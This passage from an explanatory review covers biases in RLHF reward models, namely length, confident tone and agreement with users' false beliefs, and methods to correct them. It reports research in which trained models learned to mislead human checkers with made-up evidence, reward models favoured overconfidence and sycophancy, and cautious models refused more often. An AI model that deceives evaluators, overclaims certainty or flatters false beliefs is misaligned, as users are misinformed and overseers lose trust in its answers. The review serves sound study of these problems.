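The dot product *p* · *h* measures how far the activation points in the verbose direction. In most reward models the final step is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, *w* · *h*. Removing the direction then lowers the score by (*w* · *p*)(*p* · *h*). This is also a length penalty, but it uses the model's internal representation of verbosity instead of a token count, and the reward model's weights determine its size. If the model penalises verbosity, *w* · *p* is negative and the correction raises the scores of long answers. A designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model favours or penalises verbosity.

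Fein and colleagues' main test uses school mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or long. For each question, a language model supplied a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a rewrite of the correct one with more explanation (477 words). They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The figures are percentages, before and after the correction.

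| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length. It scored 83.7% when the correct answer was verbose because it favored long answers. The correction rightly closed this gap by removing the successes that came from length, but the corrected model does no better than chance.

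The four newer models were worse at recognising a correct answer when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Removing the direction closed most of the gap for three of the models, but the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not statistically significant. Some of the penalty may have been justified, since rewriting a solution at nearly three times the length can add clutter or mistakes as well as explanation.

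Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward only when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. These are two demands, and the test measures the second. A reward model that gave 4 to every concise correct answer, 3 to every verbose correct answer and 1 to every incorrect answer would pass perfectly while still penalizing length.

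The correction helps less when the reward model picks among ordinary drafts. Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 807 new mathematics questions and kept the answer with the highest score. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy with each of the other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points, because their scores already had almost no correlation with length among the 64 drafts.

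For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. The answers chosen after the correction won more than half of length-controlled comparisons for four of the five reward models, and 46.2% for the fifth. But they didn't hold quality fixed when building this direction, as the mathematics experiment was designed to do. If the longest answers were also the most complete, removing the direction also removes some credit for completeness. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure where nobody can check the answers, and that correcting a single feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it.

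### Correcting the rankings

Length also affects the leaderboards that rank language models. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and ranks the models by how often they win. Its designers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. But the leaderboard turned out to be easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that the baseline model had a win rate of 64.3% against its own normal answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

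Their remedy is to ask what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit an equation to GPT-4's verdicts:

P(model's answer wins) = σ(model + length + instruction)

The first term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The second depends on the difference in length, scaled so that each extra word matters less than the one before. The third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted equation and averaging the predicted probabilities gives the corrected win rate. After this correction, the baseline's win rate is 41.9% when its answers are concise and 51.6% when they are verbose. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight.

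The equation can count the effect of poor quality as an effect of length. Someone could exploit this by cutting a model's weak answers down to a few characters and leaving its good ones at full length. The weak answers would lose, the equation would attribute those losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would remove the penalty. This trick raised the win rate of one set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues brought it down to 12.2% by limiting how much the length term can explain. Even without manipulation, if a model's answers are longer because they contain more information, the equation can attribute part of that advantage to length.

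"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its new ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase is 0.07, so the paper's claim that the correlation "increases significantly" is a little strong. The increase is still informative because Arena's voters were free to reward length. If GPT-4's preference for length had been only as strong as the voters', removing it should have moved the ranking away from theirs. GPT-4's preference was probably stronger, or else developers had learned to exploit it. In either case, the correction brought GPT-4's ranking closer to the voters', but it doesn't show that the voters' own preference for length was a mistake.

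Dubois and colleagues also had doubts about the voters. They call Arena a "silver standard" and suggest that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities such as factual accuracy. By August 2024, a version of Arena's ranking removed the effect of length. Huang and colleagues used this version and credit it to Chiang and colleagues, the researchers behind Arena, whose measure of style also counts headers, lists and bold text.

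So researchers first used the votes as the standard for correcting GPT-4, and then corrected the votes in a similar way. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from their corrected reward models usually agreed better with the length-adjusted version of Arena than with the ordinary one, and took this as further support for their method. But two rankings that both remove the effect of length should agree more for that reason alone. The adjusted version also estimates which model people would choose if the answers were equally long, whereas the ordinary version records their actual choices.

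### Three standards for length

Zero correlation between score and length is the easiest standard to apply because nobody has to judge the answers, but the result depends on which answers are included. On open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues' method cut the average correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. The two correlations can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. If the prompts that need long answers also happen to get high scores, scores rise with length overall, and subtracting that trend penalises longer answers to every prompt, including prompts where length never affected the score.

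Fein and colleagues' own method fails on some models if the goal is zero correlation between score and length. On RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, the correction increased this correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.37 to 0.44. Yet on the mathematics test, the same correction made the model much better at recognising verbose correct answers.

**The choice raters would make at equal length** is closer to what most people mean by judging content over length, but it is ambiguous for the ibuprofen answers because their lengths can be equalized in two ways. If answer A were padded to 300 tokens, B would probably win easily, but if B were cut to 150 tokens, the result would depend on whether the caveat was kept. The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval instead estimates the effect of length from many other comparisons, most of which don't involve caveats.

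**Equal reward for equally correct answers** works well in school mathematics, where correctness is most of what matters and is easy to check. If A and B are both correct, this standard, taken literally, gives them the same reward, and the warning about blood thinners earns nothing extra. A weaker standard, that no wrong answer should beat a right one because of its length, is much easier to accept, but it doesn't determine which of A and B is better.

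None of the three allows for a reader who has good reason to want the longer answer. A student who is stuck on a mathematics problem may learn more from a 477-word solution that explains each step than from a 171-word one, even though both are correct. Someone who only wants to check a result will prefer the short one. For that person, a penalty per token makes sense because reading takes time, even if no rater has made a mistake. The penalty should then depend on who is reading and what they asked. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* mentions a method by Bu and colleagues that partly does this, by analysing each prompt and adjusting the reward to suit it.

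## Correcting the preference for a confident tone

How confident an answer should sound depends mainly on how likely it is to be right, whereas how long it should be depends on the reader. For many questions, a developer can check how likely an answer is to be right without asking what anyone prefers. Raters are poor judges of this because they seem to notice fewer mistakes when an answer sounds confident.

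### What raters miss in an assertive answer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers. Another group, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error, leaving out refusals. An answer contains an inconsistency if it misrepresents the request, for example if a summary changes what the article said.

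| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

In cautious answers, crowdworkers reported a little over half as many factual errors as the researchers did, but in assertive answers they reported about a tenth as many. Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there.

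The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, and they acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers counted fewer than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, and nothing in the researchers' checks suggests that errors became rarer.

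Ratings of overall quality correlated with how assertive an answer seemed, at 0.68. That alone doesn't show that raters reward tone, because better answers may also sound more assured. But in a related experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn only a weak penalty for factual errors.

Training on human feedback can widen the gap between seeming right and being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that when people had a few minutes to check each answer, the share they judged correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share that was correct barely changed. Tone was only part of the reason, because the trained models also made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

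### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of being right about something. It could say that it is 95% sure, or that it is 60% sure. The Brier score compares the two claims by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The average costs are:

- claiming 95%: 0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.3625
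- claiming 60%: 0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.24

More generally, if the chance of being right is *p* and the model claims *q*, the average cost is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects the limits of the model's information, and rewording the claim can't reduce it. The second is zero only when the claim is honest. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

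A rater who likes confidence will always choose an answer stated with 95% confidence over one stated with 60%, and a reward model trained on those choices will favour overclaiming. Even a careful rater who looks up the correct answer can't tell from one case whether 60% was the right level of confidence. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right, can only be measured over many answers.

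Improper scoring rules, which can reward people for misstating their confidence, are easy to write, and some are deliberate. Wen and colleagues paid people who judged computer programs $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $4 for one given with 75% confidence. Wrong verdicts earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from reporting 50% confidence, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

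The standard for this correction is whether an answer is true and gives honest probabilities. An answer can meet this standard even if nobody likes it, and a program can score answers without a rater once the correct ones are known. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. These people were still using human judgement, but to decide what a passage meant rather than which of two answers they preferred.

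### Tying the reward for confidence to the quality of the answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on two copies of the same answer that differed only in a final line stating confidence out of ten. One copy had a random number from 7 to 10 and the other a number from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the dataset marked the answer as worse. One of these models was ArmoRM, which picked most of the winners in the Skywork collection.

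This is evidence of reward-model bias, but not directly of rater bias. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so few raters can have approved of a line such as "Confidence: 9". The reward models may have generalized a preference for assertive prose to these numbers, but the experiment doesn't show where the preference came from.

The first of their two corrections, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. (PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a common algorithm for training the policy.) It works as follows:

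1. Take recorded comparisons in which the chosen answer scores clearly higher than the rejected one.
2. Add an instruction to the prompt that asks for a confidence score.
3. Make two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, both picked at random.
4. Train the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.
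5. Train the policy with the new reward model, asking for a confidence score in some of the prompts.

In step 4, training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This procedure doesn't use known correct answers. It treats the chosen answer as right and the rejected one as wrong, although both may be right or both wrong. The pairs also show only whether confidence should be high or low, not that an answer with a 60% chance of being right should get a confidence score of 6.

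The alternative, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the policy trains. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average score is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. For an answer that scores 0.5, the same high confidence lowers the reward to 0.1, and the same low confidence raises it to 0.9.

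The adjustment pushes in a sensible direction, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Because it is linear in stated confidence, the policy does best by stating full confidence when its response is expected to beat the average and zero confidence otherwise. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 60% confidence. Training only approximates the optimum, so the flaw may matter less in practice.

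The comparison with an average is also doubtful, because only differences in score between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. A correct answer may fall below the average just because the reward model gives low scores to every answer to that question.

Leng and colleagues tested both corrections on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with six sets of questions that have known answers. *Calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *AUC* is the chance that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 means that confidence carries no information. These are results for the Llama model when it answered without reasoning first, in the order ordinary RLHF / PPO-M / PPO-C:

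| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 91.1 / 89.8 / 90.6 | 6.8 / 2.7 / 3.2 | 0.65 / 0.61 / 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.4 / 77.1 / 77.0 | 17.3 / 12.1 / 4.6 | 0.58 / 0.56 / 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.5 / 47.0 / 44.6 | 42.5 / 39.9 / 34.9 | 0.54 / 0.58 / 0.49 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.0 / 11.9 / 10.5 | 88.4 / 83.9 / 80.3 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.53 |

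Calibration error fell in every row, but most of the improvement seems to come from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C removed nearly three-quarters of the error, but confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. A model that is right 76% of the time can reach a calibration error of zero if it attaches 76% confidence to every answer, but those scores don't help a reader judge which answers are right.

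The mathematics row shows that much of the overconfidence can remain after correction. An accuracy of 11% with a calibration error of 88 points implies that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. After PPO-C, the average was still about 91%, while roughly one answer in ten was correct. The model was far more accurate on these problems when it reasoned step by step, and in that setting PPO-M reduced the calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

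The best evidence that the reward model caused the miscalibration comes from a control in which Leng and colleagues asked for confidence scores during training but kept the uncorrected reward model. Calibration error rose to 22.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 54.8 on TruthfulQA, well above the levels under ordinary RLHF. But when the Llama model answered directly, ordinary RLHF lowered the error on four of the six datasets, and accuracy also rose on those four.

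Confidence became more informative when the same confidence terms were added to a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. With Mistral reasoning step by step on school mathematics, AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and calibration error fell from 41.8 to 18.9 points. Training on the same extra data without the confidence terms gave an AUC of 0.60 and a calibration error of 34.6 points, so the data account for only part of the gain.

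### Hedged answers, right and wrong

People more often hedge in words than in numbers. Fein and colleagues tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and leaving the rest alone, which isolates the hedge much better than an instruction to sound cautious. They hold that a reward model able to do the task should score the versions in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

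It may seem unfair that a flat assertion beats an honest hedge whenever the assertion turns out right, since it could have been a lucky guess. Over many questions, though, luck averages out, and whether honesty pays depends on the gaps between the scores. Let *a* be the extra reward for being direct when right, and *b* the extra loss for being direct when wrong. Hedging pays if

p × a < (1 − p) × b

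If the reward gap between confident and hedged answers is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, hedging gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. For hedging to do so at 60%, the gap for wrong answers (*b*) must be more than one and a half times the gap for right answers (*a*). The required order of rewards is compatible with any of these thresholds, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it stops hedging.

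The five reward models' rankings were far from this order. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the older DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one just 0.7% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then removed the direction for hedging from the models' activations, as they had done for length. For Skywork-Llama-8B on mathematics, the 0.7% rose to 60.2%, and the hedged correct answer beat the direct wrong one 68.1% of the time, up from 26.5%. Averaged over the datasets, hedging now changed each model's accuracy by less than four points. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

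The removal also weakened a preference that is part of the required order. Skywork-Llama-8B had always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one on mathematics questions it could answer. Afterwards it did so only 59.9% of the time. Across all models and datasets, the figure after the removal was between 55% and 77%.

In return, the preference for directness depended more on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always preferred the direct correct answer, whether or not it could identify the correct one. After the removal, it did so 65.4% of the time when it could and 33.7% of the time when it could not. This is closer to an honest probability, but it reflects the reward model's uncertainty, and a hedge should express the uncertainty of the model that gives the answer. If the policy can answer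 a question correctly but the reward model can't identify the correct answer, this correction can reward the policy for hedging needlessly.

In a further test, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They measured the correlation between that label and whether the model could pick the correct answer unaided. The removal strength is the share of the confidence directions they subtracted, so a strength of 1.5 means they subtracted more than the full amount.

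| Reward model | No removal | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two models built on Llama. Those models already had a fairly sound link between confidence and correctness, and full removal took away part of that link along with the bias. A developer would have to tune the strength of the removal for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

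### The cost of hedging and the limits of checking

The Brier score doesn't measure much of what readers want. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and then instructions for ordinary gin. Without the instruction to sound cautious, the same model gave a sloe gin recipe that wrongly described sloes as prune plums but would still have been more useful to someone trying to make the drink.

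A model can improve its average Brier score by declining hard questions, since the unavoidable part of the expected score, *p*(1 − *p*), is small when the probability *p* of a correct answer is close to 1. Constant hedging is also a problem, because it takes time to read, and if every answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure", readers will learn to skip the phrase, even when it matters. Raters gave the cautious answers the lowest marks for quality, and those marks were probably in part a fair judgement of usefulness. A correction that treats them entirely as bias would overcorrect.

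The need for known answers is a tighter limit, because many important tasks have none. Leng and colleagues avoid needing them during training by using recorded choices or reward scores, but these reintroduce the raters' mistakes. If a rater chose an answer because its assertive tone hid an error, PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on that answer. The method should work where raters usually pick the right answer, but confidence does the most damage where they don't.

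When a model gives advice, it is often unclear what a stated probability refers to. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job for a start-up. The model can say that the company has a 40% chance of surviving three years, and comparing such forecasts with what happens will help show whether they are calibrated. But "I'm 70% sure you should go" has no comparable outcome to check it against. Even if the person goes and regrets it, the advice may have been right, because staying might have been worse.

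Moral questions are harder still, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to score a model against, even if correct answers exist, as many philosophers believe. Comparing a model's confidence in a moral claim with the share of people who accept it would make approval the standard again. A developer can still check whether the model's confidence levels are coherent. A model that is 80% sure that a lie would be wrong, and 80% sure that it would not be, has made a mistake whether or not the lie would be wrong.

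## Correcting agreement with users' false beliefs

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that they think it can. It can't, so a good answer will correct them. If the user had been right, a good answer would have agreed. The standard is truth, as it was for confidence, but here whether the same words of agreement are a fault depends on what the user believes. A correction to the reward model therefore needs some way to tell whether the user is wrong.

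### How much raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a weight α to every feature at once:

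P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Because the weights are all fitted together, the weight on agreement estimates how much agreement adds when two answers are equally truthful and match on the other features.

The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature shifted an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

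As with length, training can magnify a small preference for agreement. If agreement alone raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.24. Under ideal training with β at 5, a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 59% of the time.

It is less clear that these raters were rewarding agreement with falsehoods. GPT-4 judged truthfulness, and where it missed an error, the weight on agreement could have reflected some of the effect of truthfulness. The fit also gives agreement the same weight whether the user was right, wrong or expressing a taste. Sharma and colleagues tested responses to false beliefs more directly in a separate experiment. People usually preferred a correct answer to a well-written one that confirmed a user's mistake, but not always.

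Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by having a language model label users' claims and grade how far each answer agreed with those claims, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

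| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so some of the weight they found on agreement may come from cases where agreeing was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest for invalid claims. Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries, shows hardly any preference for agreement. Some categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so small differences could be noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude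 that the data don't support the simple claim that annotators generally prefer agreement. That seems right, but a developer who trained on Arena votes would still have reason to worry about rewarding agreement with invalid claims.

### From a small preference to more agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out what training does with such a preference. Their general result, that training makes a feature more common when it goes with higher reward, takes a simple form when every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the same average over the corrections. After ideal training, the share that agree is

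p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

This is larger than *p* exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

Take the question about muscle, with β at 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 1.0, and every correction earns 0.5. Then *m*₁ is e^1.0, or about 2.72, and *m*₀ is e^0.5, or about 1.65. Agreement rises to

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1.65) ≈ 0.41

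With β at 5, agreement would rise to 84%. But if the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise that to only 1.6%, because the reward has little agreement to amplify when the model already assigns high probability to the correct answer.

When rewards vary within each group, the averages of the rewards themselves can mislead. Suppose every agreeing answer still earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% are superb and earn 3. Corrections then have a much lower average reward. With β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. With β at 5, training is stronger and concentrates on the few superb corrections, so agreement falls almost to zero. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this example, and they therefore limit some of their results to light training, where the average rewards do determine whether agreement rises or falls.

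### Tracing the reward back to raters

The reward gap has to come from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. For a given prompt, let *P* be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair. Their bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

This is the average Bradley-Terry score gap, so if the model fits the raters' choices exactly, B equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. A reward model would learn the gap of 0.5 in the muscle example from raters who chose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time.

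Counting how often agreement wins isn't enough to predict the effect of training, because raters' strong dislike of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but B is −0.09, so light training would reduce agreement.

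Real choices don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, and Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which B is positive but the learned reward favours correction. They prove that this can't happen if B is large enough relative to the fitting error. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's probabilities are off by two percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 guarantees that the learned reward favours agreement.

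B measures bias towards whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for prompts that take opposite sides of the same issue. A dataset with equal numbers of users on each side doesn't remove this bias, and may train the reward model to favor agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief. A rater may know that the user is wrong but prefer an answer that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may share the false belief and choose the answer that seems true. If the second reason is important, the preference should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since whoever wrote the mistaken claim probably believes it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that data collected this way produce more sycophantic reward models than data from independent raters, but they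 do not test this.

The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues only partly fit this conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters. A proper test would have the person who wrote each prompt and someone else judge the same pairs of answers. If the conjecture is right, developers could reduce the preference for agreement by using independent raters, without having to decide which beliefs are false. This would help less with popular misconceptions, which many independent raters would share.

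### How often the reward favours agreement

To measure how often reward models favor agreement over accuracy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

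On most prompts, the reward favoured correction. Under best-of-N sampling, as N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

The 30–40% figure is a rough one. The two instructions also produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have liked the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers. Their list of prompt templates even includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the total, a higher score for agreement on them was no fault. The experiment also doesn't establish that raters are the source of the gap, because nobody asked raters to choose between these answers. (In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, raters did favour sycophantic answers more often than the reward models, but on questions of opinion.)

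### A penalty for agreeing with falsehoods

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward for each answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and leaving all other rewards unchanged. The correction is meant to keep training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than the starting model did.

The size of the penalty follows from the formula for the share of agreeing answers. Subtracting λ from every agreeing answer's reward multiplies *m*₁ by e^(−βλ). For the share to stay at *p*, the two averages must be equal:

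e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, so λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. In the muscle example, λ is ln(2.72 / 1.65), or 0.5. This penalty lowers the reward for agreeing answers to 0.5, the same as for corrections, and agreement falls from 41% back to 30%.

Many other changes to the reward would also bring agreement back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this change gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It changes only the balance between answers that agree with the false belief and answers that correct it. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay exactly as ordinary training would have left them.

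A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average, but not on each prompt. Suppose the reward for agreement is 1.0 higher than for correction on one prompt and the same on another, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time on both. With β at 1, a shared penalty of 0.55 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to about 40% on the first prompt and falls to about 20% on the second.

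The penalty also requires a detector that can recognize agreement during training. A user's belief may be implicit in how they phrase a question, and an answer can endorse it by leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit those mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) as evidence that the approach can work. Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model. They then subtracted a penalty for those markers from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this penalty reduced sycophancy in several open models when tested with best-of-N sampling.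 The result supports penalising a signal of agreement in general, but Shapira and colleagues leave for future work whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Why removing a direction does not work

Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model needs outside information about who is right. They first measured the problem on multiple-choice questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model agreed with it.

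| Reward model | Wrong suggestions accepted (%) | Right suggestions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

The reward models had picked the right answer to all of these questions when the user suggested none, so an ideal model would accept every right suggestion and no wrong ones. DeBERTa accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so the user's opinion seems to have disrupted its choices more than it pulled them toward the user's answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B often accepted both kinds.

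Fein and colleagues then tried removing a direction, which had worked fairly well for length and hedging. This direction separated answers that repeated the user's suggestion from answers that differed from it. To measure good agreement, they took questions that the reward model got wrong without a suggestion and counted how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer. Some of the results are shown below, as percentages before and after the removal.

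| Reward model and questions | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench (mixed tasks) | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |
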